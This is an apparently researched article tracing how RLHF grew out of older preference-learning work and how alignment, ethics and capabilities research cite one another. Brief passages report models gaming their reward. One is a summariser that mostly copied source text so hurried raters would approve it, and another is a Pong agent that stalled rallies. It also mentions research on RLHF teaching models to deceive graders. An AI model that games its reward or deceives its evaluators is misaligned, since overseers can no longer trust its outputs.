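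Kirchner and colleagues also gathered 1,679 non-alignment preprints that the alignment papers cited. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets by title and abstract. Given one paper from each set, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They considered this a good result because they wanted a tool for finding new alignment papers, but it also means that alignment papers often read much like the work they build on. The classifier distinguished alignment papers from quantum physics papers more easily.

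### Did RLHF stop being a safety topic?

Safety papers used to be rare at the main machine-learning conferences. A 2026 classification covered all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, except those for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model classified each paper as safety research or not, based on its title and abstract. By this count, safety papers made up 0.3% of the total in 2019 (9 of 2,701), 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979).

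Most of the new authors came from outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text (about 16%) had one. The search probably missed around a tenth of such links, far too few to change the result.

One explanation is that ideas from safety research reached a much larger group of people. Another is that researchers who would have written much the same papers anyway now describe them as safety work, or that the classifier labels them that way. Such labelling is a particular problem for research on human feedback. The classification put 457 papers under "alignment training", its second-largest safety topic after interpretability. If one of them proposes a better way to train on preferences and tests it on how helpful the answers are,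 its abstract will describe the method, but usually not enough of the motive to show whether the paper is alignment or capabilities research.

The number of papers about RLHF itself has risen even faster. A 2026 genealogy of safety research counted arXiv preprints whose title or abstract mentioned RLHF, reward models, direct preference optimization or similar terms. There were 25 in 2021, 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025. According to the genealogy, the number grew because RLHF "stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice".

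The same project counted all safety preprints, each only once, and found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. This was an elevenfold increase, while RLHF papers increased 71-fold. Safety researchers alone are unlikely to have produced that difference unless a large share of them had switched to RLHF.

However, some of the increase comes from changes in vocabulary. Direct preference optimization did not exist before 2023. Some researchers also used an older name, preference-based reinforcement learning, so a search for the newer terms would miss many of their papers. The true starting figure was probably above 25.

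The claim that RLHF stopped being a safety topic is harder to defend, since RLHF may well have remained one while becoming standard practice. A keyword search doesn't distinguish a paper on how RLHF might teach models to deceive their graders from a paper on how to make RLHF cheaper. The conference classification, which was meant to separate safety from capabilities, still included hundreds of safety papers on alignment training.

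Researchers also tend to stop mentioning a method in abstracts once it has become entirely routine engineering. Almost every paper on neural networks relies on backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training them, but hardly any mentions it in the abstract. If Merton's obliteration were complete for RLHF, we would expect mentions of it to fall even as its use grew. Mentions were still rising in 2025, which suggests that researchers regarded RLHF as an open research problem.

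The genealogy's explanation would not be hard to test properly. Someone could draw 100 papers at random from 2021–22 and 100 from 2025, then record whether each paper's authors had ties to safety organisations and whether its introduction gave a safety reason for the work. If RLHF research moved away from safety, the share of papers meeting each criterion should have fallen sharply.

### Whose papers do people cite?

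Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared companies with universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, all with at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so OpenAI got half of a paper's citations if it employed two of the four authors.

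After this adjustment, the companies had 1,527 papers with an average of 78 citations each, and the universities had 3,578 with an average of 22. The companies' lead in citations was even clearer in safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations there than any of the universities, mainly for work on testing models and on alignment, a category that includes reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback.

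Yet the dataset seems to be missing the InstructGPT paper, the most important RLHF paper of the period, as Strauss and colleagues note in a footnote. That paper had about 13,000 citations, and all of its authors were at OpenAI. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total for all generative AI research in the dataset, 17,709, by almost three quarters. It has about as many citations as all 433 of the University of Washington's papers combined. The companies' lead is therefore larger than the published figures suggest, but it may also depend on a very small number of papers.

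These totals measure influence, not exchange between groups. An Anthropic paper cited 50 times by Anthropic researchers gets the same score as a paper cited once by each of 50 universities. To learn whether human feedback research crossed from one group to another, we would need to know who cited it. Strauss and colleagues also point out that their figures don't account for originality, since academics often establish the basic concepts that companies then refine, and they give reinforcement learning as an example.

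They found "surprisingly little" coauthorship between the companies and the universities, though they add that academics constantly move to company labs and back. A researcher who changes jobs can bring a method along without writing a joint paper.

### Who writes with whom?

The Columbia sociologists' map of collaboration, which Thieser and colleagues use as evidence for a "space between fields", shows how much such people matter. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The sociologists wanted to capture what people in the field regard as its canon, so they chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking their choices against experts' reading lists. Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network.

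The sociologists identified brokers using betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Authors with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of the network but more than 60% of those with high betweenness. Most had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but they were less central than elite universities and collaborated less widely.

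This fits Burt's account of brokers well, but some of the pattern comes from how betweenness is calculated. An author with only one paper always has a betweenness of zero, because that paper already links all of the author's contacts to one another. Authors with several affiliations will usually have several papers, so they would tend to score higher even if changing jobs made no difference. A fairer test would compare them with authors who stayed in one place and wrote the same number of papers.

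The sample may also exaggerate the role of universities. One reader told the sociologists that the MATS fellowship programme alone had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as in the whole network. Fellows in such programmes often have mentors who work at companies, but may list their university as their affiliation. The sociologists agreed that this could bias their results and planned to check it.

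The largest coauthorship study is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in that author's papers, and kept the 4,564 authors who had written at least two papers.

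They found a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that about five in six links joined members of the same group. The figure was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher. These three percentages are exactly consistent if every link joins two people who each count as either safety or ethics researchers. On that assumption, about 47 of every 100 links join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. If the same people had paired up at random, about 49 would have joined one of each, so safety and ethics researchers write together roughly a third as often as expected by chance.

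The assumption does not allow for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. If the 83.1% excludes them, it applies only to specialists, and a reader could easily conclude that the two communities are further apart than they are.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the two groups. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random without changing the network, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few researchers having very many coauthors. The results for distance are more convincing. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. However, the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was slightly lower, at 15.0%, so ethics research seems to be loosely connected in general.

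These results don't measure the gap between safety and capabilities research, because the study excludes papers that are about neither safety nor ethics. The study also can't separate the three groups that work on human feedback. "Human feedback" was one of its safety keywords, so a robotics paper on human feedback would count as safety research if the language model didn't screen it out. "Human-in-the-loop" was an ethics keyword, so a paper that used both phrases would appear to connect the safety and ethics communities, even though its author might belong to neither.

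Safety and ethics researchers publish at many of the same conferences and share a good deal of terminology, but they seldom write together. So shared conferences and vocabulary don't prove that alignment and preference-learning researchers are in close contact. I would not apply the one-third figure to these two groups, though, because they have more mathematics in common than safety and ethics researchers do.

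### The missing study

Nobody appears to have published a direct study of citations between alignment research and preference-learning research. Kirchner and colleagues came closest with their 1,679 cited preprints. Sorting these by field would have shown where alignment researchers got their ideas in 2022, but they used the list only to train and test their classifier. The paper on the 2026 conference classification mentions citation networks as possible future work. Individual papers' reference lists can show that one paper borrowed from another, but not how common such borrowing was.

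The hardest part of such a study would be deciding which papers belong to which group. Estimates of the number of AI safety articles alone differ by a factor of almost 300. The highest comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024. ETO says these are 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

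| Source | What it covers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia sociologists | Hand-picked canon, 2015–2025 | 200 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 |
| 2026 conference classification | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 |
| *Mind the Gap!* | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics |
| Toner and Acharya | Eight citation clusters, including some irrelevant papers | 15,197 |
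| ETO | English-language articles, 2019–2024 | About 56,000 |

A broad definition of safety changes both the size of the field and who appears in it. The ten companies with the most safety articles in the ETO data include IBM and the engineering firm Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps the terms in peer-reviewed safety papers and finds a cluster on safe reinforcement learning, which is mostly about controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments. It presents AI safety as a natural extension of older engineering practice. A reader who started from this literature would find many links between safety and control engineering, but might miss most of the alignment researchers who study human feedback.

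Keywords are especially unsuitable for separating the groups here, because all three use the phrase "human feedback". Toner and Acharya used it as a search term for safety research, as did Roytburg and Miller. It would be better to define the groups in two other ways and see whether the results agree. One definition could count authors as alignment researchers if they have worked for a safety organisation, received money from a safety funder or posted on the Alignment Forum. The other could sort papers by the purpose stated in their introductions, which someone would have to read. Some papers belong to several groups, such as the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The study should split these between the groups, and then repeat the analysis without them.

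Researchers could sort papers into preference-learning, alignment and capabilities research, then calculate nine ratios for each year, covering each group's citations to itself and to the other two. The baseline should include only papers that were already out when the citing paper appeared, and compare papers of similar age and fame. Otherwise one very famous paper could make a whole group look popular. Researchers could then shuffle the group labels a thousand times, as Roytburg and Miller did, to see how large a gap arises by chance.

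The timing of any change in citation rates would matter more than the average rate. If alignment papers cited preference-learning research at close to the chance rate until 2020 and much less afterwards, alignment researchers might have absorbed what they needed, or they might have begun citing the 2017 paper instead of its predecessors. If capabilities papers cited alignment research heavily in 2022 and 2023 and later cited software and textbooks instead, that would support the view that ideas move first through direct contact and later in packaged form.

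Researchers would need to read the papers as well as calculate ratios. A random sample of a few hundred citing sentences would show how often authors used a method and how often they only mentioned it. To detect obliteration, the researchers would also have to look for use without citation. The Bradley–Terry loss is easy to recognise in equations or code, so they could find papers that use it and count how many credit anyone for it.

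The study would have to include forum posts and company reports. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers in three academic databases and warned that a lot of interesting work appeared only in preprints, blog posts or comments on blog posts. They thought this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. They also noted that some organisations had decided, for security reasons, not to publish most of their work, and suspected that this might partly explain why they found so few papers on reward hacking.

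Commercial secrecy has since become a problem too, because citation studies can't trace methods that companies keep to themselves. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. Tracing unpublished methods would also require interviewing engineers.

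## What has alignment research taken from older work on preferences?

Authors sometimes state what they took from earlier work and what they changed, so we can trace some borrowing without a citation study. Alignment researchers working on human feedback borrowed a formula from psychology and statistics for turning choices into scores. They also borrowed from machine learning, taking the idea of inferring a reward from behaviour and several ways to train agents on approval or comparisons. Each time they left out part of the earlier work, and other researchers have since returned to some of what was omitted.

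### Scores from choices

The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no natural unit, such as how serious people consider a crime, so he asked people which of two crimes was worse. In his 1927 model, the impression a crime makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. The more lopsided the vote between two crimes, the further apart they are in seriousness. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 is much the same but uses a slightly different curve.

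In 1959 another psychologist, R. Duncan Luce, published a rule for choices among any number of options. If $S$ is the set of options and $r_i$ is the score of option $i$, the probability of choosing $i$ is

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{r_j}}$$

With two options, Luce's choice rule is the Bradley–Terry formula. Luce derived the rule from the axiom that an individual's odds of picking one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee should still do so after the café adds juice to the menu.

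Christiano and colleagues credited Bradley, Terry and Luce and applied their formula to video clips. A clip consists of many steps, so they added up the predicted rewards of the steps:

$$\hat P(c^1\succ c^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Here $c^1$ and $c^2$ are the two clips, and $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ is the predicted reward for taking action $a_t$ after observing $o_t$ at step $t$.

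Alignment research kept the formula but used it for a different purpose. Thurstone wanted the scale itself, so misplacing a few crimes on it would have done little harm. In RLHF, the system is optimised against the scale, so it can end up choosing an option whose score is mistakenly high. Luce's axiom also described one person at a time (his book is called *Individual Choice Behavior*), whereas the 2017 team sometimes fitted a single set of scores to the choices of several contractors.

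### Rewards from behaviour

In their 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked which reward function would make a person's observed behaviour optimal. A great many reward functions would. For instance, if every action earns zero, all behaviour is optimal. So Ng and Russell needed extra rules to pick out a sensible reward function.

Christiano and colleagues still treated the reward as an unknown to be estimated, but they dropped the demonstrations, so they no longer had to assume that the person can do the task well. Comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do, but some remains. When the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the team rescaled the rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread.

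"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) described its method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues had introduced in 2016. In that framework, a person and a robot play a game in which both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person can teach by demonstrating, and the robot can have good reasons to ask questions. In the 2017 method, the person can only say which of two clips of the agent's behaviour is better.

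The 2017 reference list includes three works by Russell: the 2000 algorithms, the cooperative framework, and a *Scientific American* article about the dangers of very capable robots. Preference-learning and alignment research were therefore already closely connected, at least around Russell. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) write in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that later RLHF papers rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable method, and they think the two approaches deserve a proper comparison.

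### Training by approval

In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, presented a system called TAMER. A person watches an agent play a game such as Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. TAMER learns to predict these signals, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer has already thought about an action's consequences, so the agent doesn't need to add up future rewards. Christiano and colleagues also replaced the human evaluator with a learned model, but they added up its predictions over time. This makes it important that raters don't look ahead. Suppose one rater marks down a clip because a car is about to crash, and another marks down the next clip because it shows the crash. The algorithm would then count the crash twice. The team told contractors to "only decide on events you actually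 witness in the clip" and, for Atari games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

For language models, this difference has mostly disappeared. A contractor usually judges a complete answer and no further reward follows, so one judgement covers everything, much as it did in TAMER.

The 2017 team also didn't need a person to give feedback the whole time the agent was learning. In some earlier systems, including one for controlling a prosthetic arm, the agent learned only while a person was giving feedback. That would be impractical for Atari games, which require more play than anyone would sit through.

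### Comparisons instead of rewards

Preference-based reinforcement learning is the closest ancestor of RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011, one led by Riad Akrour and the other by Weiwei Cheng. (Eyke Hüllermeier, who worked with Cheng, is also an author of Kaufmann's survey.)

In 2012, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier, Cheng and a colleague set out a formal framework for reinforcement learning from preferences. One of their examples was a simulated cancer treatment, where an ordinary reward function has to assign a number to a patient's death. They instead had the system learn from rankings of the available actions, which required no reward function. The 2017 team did not adopt this part of their work.

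Akrour and colleagues' 2012 system showed an expert one behaviour after another and asked whether each was better than the best so far. It chose the next behaviour by estimating how much the expert's answer would help. Their experiments used small problems, with continuous tasks of only four degrees of freedom. The reward had to be a weighted sum of hand-written features.

Aaron Wilson and colleagues, also in 2012, asked for comparisons between pairs of short stretches of behaviour instead of whole attempts. They assumed that the person answering had an ideal policy in mind and judged behaviour by its distance from that policy. They then used a Bayesian calculation to estimate the policy from the answers. A computer generated those answers from the same model, so the study left open whether the method would work with real people.

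Christiano and colleagues took the basic loop from Akrour's group and the short clips from Wilson's. They replaced the hand-written features with neural networks and chose which questions to ask with a much cruder rule, where the earlier work had used careful calculations.

### The 2017 experiments

The training system had three parts that ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
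2. The system picked pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sent them to a person, who could choose one, call it a tie or decline to compare them.
3. The reward model trained on all the answers so far in the robot tasks, and on the latest 3,000 in the Atari games.

The reward model consisted of three neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the answers. To choose questions, the system drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three networks disagreed most.

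The team first used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent. But the environment can still reveal the goal. In the usual robot simulations, for example, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so an agent could learn that falling is bad without human help. The team removed these endings and blacked out the scores on the Atari screens.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more real reward, agents did slightly better than those trained directly on that reward. The team attributed this to the learned reward also giving credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. In the "Ant" task, human comparisons worked much better than the program's, apparently because people had been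 told to prefer a robot standing upright.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the team collected 5,500 human comparisons for each. Agents trained on computer-generated answers matched or nearly matched ordinary training on Pong and BeamRider, but never did on Space Invaders or Breakout. A set of human answers was often about as useful as a computer-generated set 40% smaller. In Q\*bert, an agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback beat the standard algorithm, which rarely passed another car by chance, while the raters rewarded any progress towards passing one.

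The team then turned to behaviour with no existing reward function:

| Behaviour | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| A one-legged robot doing repeated backflips | 900 |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 |
| A car in Enduro keeping level with the others | About 1,300 |

These are the best-known results, but the evidence for them is mainly a set of videos, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves. The comparison between human and computer-generated answers is also fairly weak, because each human result comes from a single training run.

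The team also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Choosing questions by disagreement was worse than choosing at random on some tasks. Collecting all the comparisons at the start was much worse than collecting them throughout training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on forever.

What was new was the scale. Christiano and colleagues say so themselves, and their comparison with Akrour's work is helpful here: they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons but used less than ten times as much human time, because short clips are quick to judge. For the Atari games, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps out of 50 million, or 0.55%. (This fits the "less than 1%" in one version of the paper better than the "about 0.1%" in Christiano and colleagues' conference abstract.)

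The cost estimates help to explain why "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" dropped so much of the older work on choosing questions. About 5,000 comparisons cost some $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Akrour and Wilson had worked hard to get the most out of each answer, but this became less urgent once an answer cost less than a cent.

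### Who still cites the older work?

Three later OpenAI papers applied the method to language models: first *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), then *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), and then InstructGPT. The table below gives an illustrative count from the reference lists, and the choice of older works is a matter of judgement.

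| Older work | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone (1927) | No | No | No | No |
| Bradley and Terry (1952) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Luce (1959) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ng and Russell (2000) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Knox and Stone (2009) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Akrour and colleagues (2011, 2012) | Yes | No | No | No |
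| Wilson and colleagues (2012) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) | Yes | No | No | No |

All three later papers cite the 2017 one and use the older mathematics. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts and trained the reward model with Luce's rule for four options, without mentioning Luce. They refer to a "long history" of learning reward models from people, but the earliest example they cite is from 2017.

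This fits a pattern Merton described in which credit goes to a more recent author, as the 2017 paper had become a convenient substitute for everything before it. It also resembles what he called obliteration by incorporation, in which people stop naming a source because everyone already knows the idea, but it came too early for that. Few people knew about RLHF in 2019, and preprints about it were still rare in 2021. Ignorance of the older work can't be the explanation either, since Paul Christiano worked on all four papers.

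All three later papers cite *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which cites Fürnkranz's 2012 framework, so readers could still trace the connection. The later authors also still cited other old papers. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, cite papers from 1989, 1994 and 2002 on ranking search results, which was closer to their own problem of comparing texts.

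Four papers that share an author show the habits of one group. Researchers elsewhere kept citing the preference-learning literature, and some went back to it for an idea that the 2017 team had not used.

### Games between answers

Suppose a language model can give three answers to a question, X, Y and Z. People prefer X to Y 51% of the time, X to Z 51% of the time, and Y to Z 90% of the time. X beats both other answers, but a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair will rank Y first.

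When each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, Y wins 139 times (49 against X and 90 against Z), X wins 102 times (51 against each), and Z wins 59 times (49 against X and 10 against Y). The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for Y, 0 for X and −0.62 for Z. Under these scores, people would prefer Y to X 63% of the time, but they actually prefer it 49% of the time. More data won't help, because no set of three scores can reproduce the preference percentages for all three pairs.

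The ranking also depends on which comparisons people make. With 1,000 comparisons between X and Y but only 40 between each of them and Z, the reward model ranks X first. A company could therefore reverse the ranking by collecting data from a better model that seldom produces Z, even if nobody changed their mind.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a method that avoids both problems. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which looks at two answers together and predicts how likely people are to prefer one over the other. They then treat training as a game between two policies. Each gives an answer to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The aim is to find

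$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that an answer from policy $\pi$ beats one from its rival $\pi'$. In words, $\pi^*$ is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. It wins at least half the time against any rival.

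In the example, the solution is always to answer X. Any policy that sometimes answers Y or Z will lose to it slightly more than half the time. (This leaves out the KL penalty, which the researchers add in practice.)

Sometimes no answer beats all the others. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of people and three answers. Type 1 always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, type 2 always prefers 1 to 3, and type 3 always prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. The population as a whole therefore prefers 2 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 2, as in rock, paper, scissors.

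If type 1 is slightly rarer than the other two, a reward model gives answer 1 the highest score, and a system that maximises this score always gives answer 1. If type 1 becomes slightly more common, the system switches entirely to answer 2. The Nash equilibrium barely changes. When type 1 makes up 32.3% of people and the others 33.8% each, the equilibrium is to give answers 1 and 2 with probability 33.8% each and answer 3 with probability 32.3%.

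Alignment research has taken an idea from dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner has to find a good option when it can only see which of two options wins. Researchers applied dueling bandits to search results in 2009. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) explain that the idea saw little practical use because training two policies against each other is unstable and storing two large models takes a lot of memory. They proved that one policy is enough, because the game between the two is symmetric. Their algorithm samples several attempts from a single policy, compares them in pairs, and uses each attempt's share of wins as its reward. In simulated control tasks, it learned faster than methods with a reward model and also handled circular preferences.

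Bilal Piot links several parts of this history. He coauthored a 2016 paper on learning rewards from people's scores, which Christiano and colleagues cite, and they thank him for reading drafts of the 2017 paper. He and Matthieu Geist, who also worked on the 2016 paper, later coauthored *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. In Burt's terms Piot looks like a broker, although we can't tell from the acknowledgements what he contributed to the 2017 paper.

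Comparing answers takes more computation than scoring them. A reward model can score 64 answers in 64 steps, but those answers form 2,016 pairs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello et al., 2024) made the approach easier to adopt by connecting it to a simpler method. According to Munos and colleagues, running that method on fresh answers from the model approximates the same equilibrium.

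### Rules for combining votes

Swamy and colleagues call the equilibrium in this game the minimax winner, a name from social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn many people's preferences into one decision. They cite work on it by voting theorists going back to 1965. If two groups of people have the same minimax winner, combining the groups can't change the result, which is useful when pooling several preference datasets.

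Voting theory also helps explain what reward models do. Swamy and colleagues compare them to a rule that picks the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most rivals. But their formula adds up margins of victory, which is the Borda rule. The two rules agree in Swamy and colleagues' example but not in the case of X, Y and Z, where X beats the most rivals and Y has the largest total margin. When every pair of options is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model gives the same ranking as the Borda rule.

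X is not obviously the better choice. The percentages in the example would arise if 51% of people thought X was the best answer and the other 49% thought it was the worst. A system that always answers X would then give 49% of people the answer they like least, while one that always answers Y would do so to at most 10%. But the same percentages could come from people who are almost indifferent about X and answer nearly at random, in which case choosing X does little harm. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money, and it is hard to tell real disagreement from noise in such data.

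The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, when there are three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. The Bradley–Terry model fails the second condition, since it can rank Y ahead of X only because of how well Y does against a third option, Z.

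Even if a million raters produced the percentages for X, Y and Z, someone would still have to decide how to combine them. This is a problem for Leike and colleagues' claim, which Lambert and colleagues quote, that reward modelling is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" if people supply enough feedback. The claim is reasonable about the content of the feedback, because a company can ask whomever it likes.

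In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued for bringing in social choice theory deliberately. Russell and Nathan Lambert co-wrote the paper, so this import again came through people already working on alignment or RLHF. By June 2026 there was enough research for a survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), which covers proofs that common alignment methods violate desirable voting properties under certain conditions. It also cautions that classical social choice misses some distinctive features of alignment. For example, a language model can produce more answers than anyone could rank, unlike an election with a short list of candidates.

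How far companies have adopted these ideas is much harder to judge. In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write and vote on. But the usual training methods of 2026 don't require a Nash equilibrium or an explicit voting rule. Direct preference optimization still relies on the Bradley–Terry model, and verifiable rewards avoid the problem of disagreement among raters because they don't use raters. Companies could be using these ideas privately, but we can't tell from the research literature.

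### Did hidden assumptions come with the methods?

Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF inherited assumptions from older work and that nobody has properly examined them. They trace this history from the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662 that told readers to weigh goods and evils by their probability, through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to calculate pleasure, utility theory, and control theory. They distinguish "assumptions", which a theory states openly, from "presumptions", which people follow in practice. The assumptions include the ideas that all preferences can be measured and that a higher reward means better behaviour. The presumptions include the ideas that one model can represent many people and that changes in people's preferences over time don't matter much.

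Lambert and colleagues' strongest example is the assumption that a single score can represent what people prefer. It can be traced from Bradley and Terry to the 2017 paper, and then to three papers that used the formula without citing its inventors. InstructGPT doesn't refer to Luce or the axiom behind the formula. The evidence for a longer history is weaker. A resemblance between RLHF and a book from 1662 doesn't show that one influenced the other, and Lambert and colleagues themselves mark some links in their timeline as only conceptual.

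"Hidden" is also too strong a word for several items. Christiano and colleagues point out in a footnote that their formula assumes people don't care when things happen within a clip. Ouyang and colleagues spend several paragraphs on whose preferences their models follow. They write that matching the average contractor's preferences may be undesirable, for example when a text mainly affects a minority, and that no system can suit everyone. Engineers also don't simply assume that more reward is better. Ziegler and colleagues added a KL penalty partly because they didn't trust the reward model's scores for unfamiliar text.

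Other presumptions did not come from older work. One is that a reward model's preferences come only from the data collected to train it. This is doubtful, because the reward model starts out as a language model with biases of its own. The presumption could not have come from Bentham or the control theorists, who had no pretrained models.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing, which is that alignment researchers adopted the older fields' formulas more readily than those fields' doubts about them. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published experiments in which people's choices formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can explain. None of the four papers in the table cites Tversky, but Munos and Swamy both do when they explain why they want to do without a reward model.

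## How did training on human feedback become ordinary engineering?

When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI systems on expensive human judgements was impractical. Six years later, Meta collected more than a million such judgements for a chatbot, Llama 2-Chat, and published a detailed account of how it had used them. By then, RLHF had passed through several teams at OpenAI, and some of the people who developed it had taken it to Anthropic. Also in 2023, a group at Stanford found a way to train on human judgements without reinforcement learning, which made the method much easier for others to use.

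### The handovers at OpenAI

Christiano was mainly interested in how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. The schemes he had in mind all involved learning from expensive human judgements, so he wanted to get the simplest version working first. He considered having a program stand in for the human raters, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. This project became the 2017 paper on simulated robots and Atari games.

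Work on language models came next, and it took about two and a half times as long as Christiano had planned. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford built a prototype with LSTMs, an older type of neural network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and go on to debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

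Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one cheerfully and the other with vivid description. After only 5,000 human judgements per task, raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% of the time for description. The other two tasks were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, with up to 60,000 judgements each. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% of the time for news.

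The summarising results looked better than they were, because the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and a rater in a hurry can quickly check for copying. Raters slightly preferred an even cruder method, taking the first three sentences of the original.

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of their data. They collected judgements continuously while the model trained, so by the time they spotted a careless rater, the model might already have learned from that person's answers. The set-up was also fragile. One bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. Raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the reversed reward favoured it, and by morning the model was producing only sexually explicit text.

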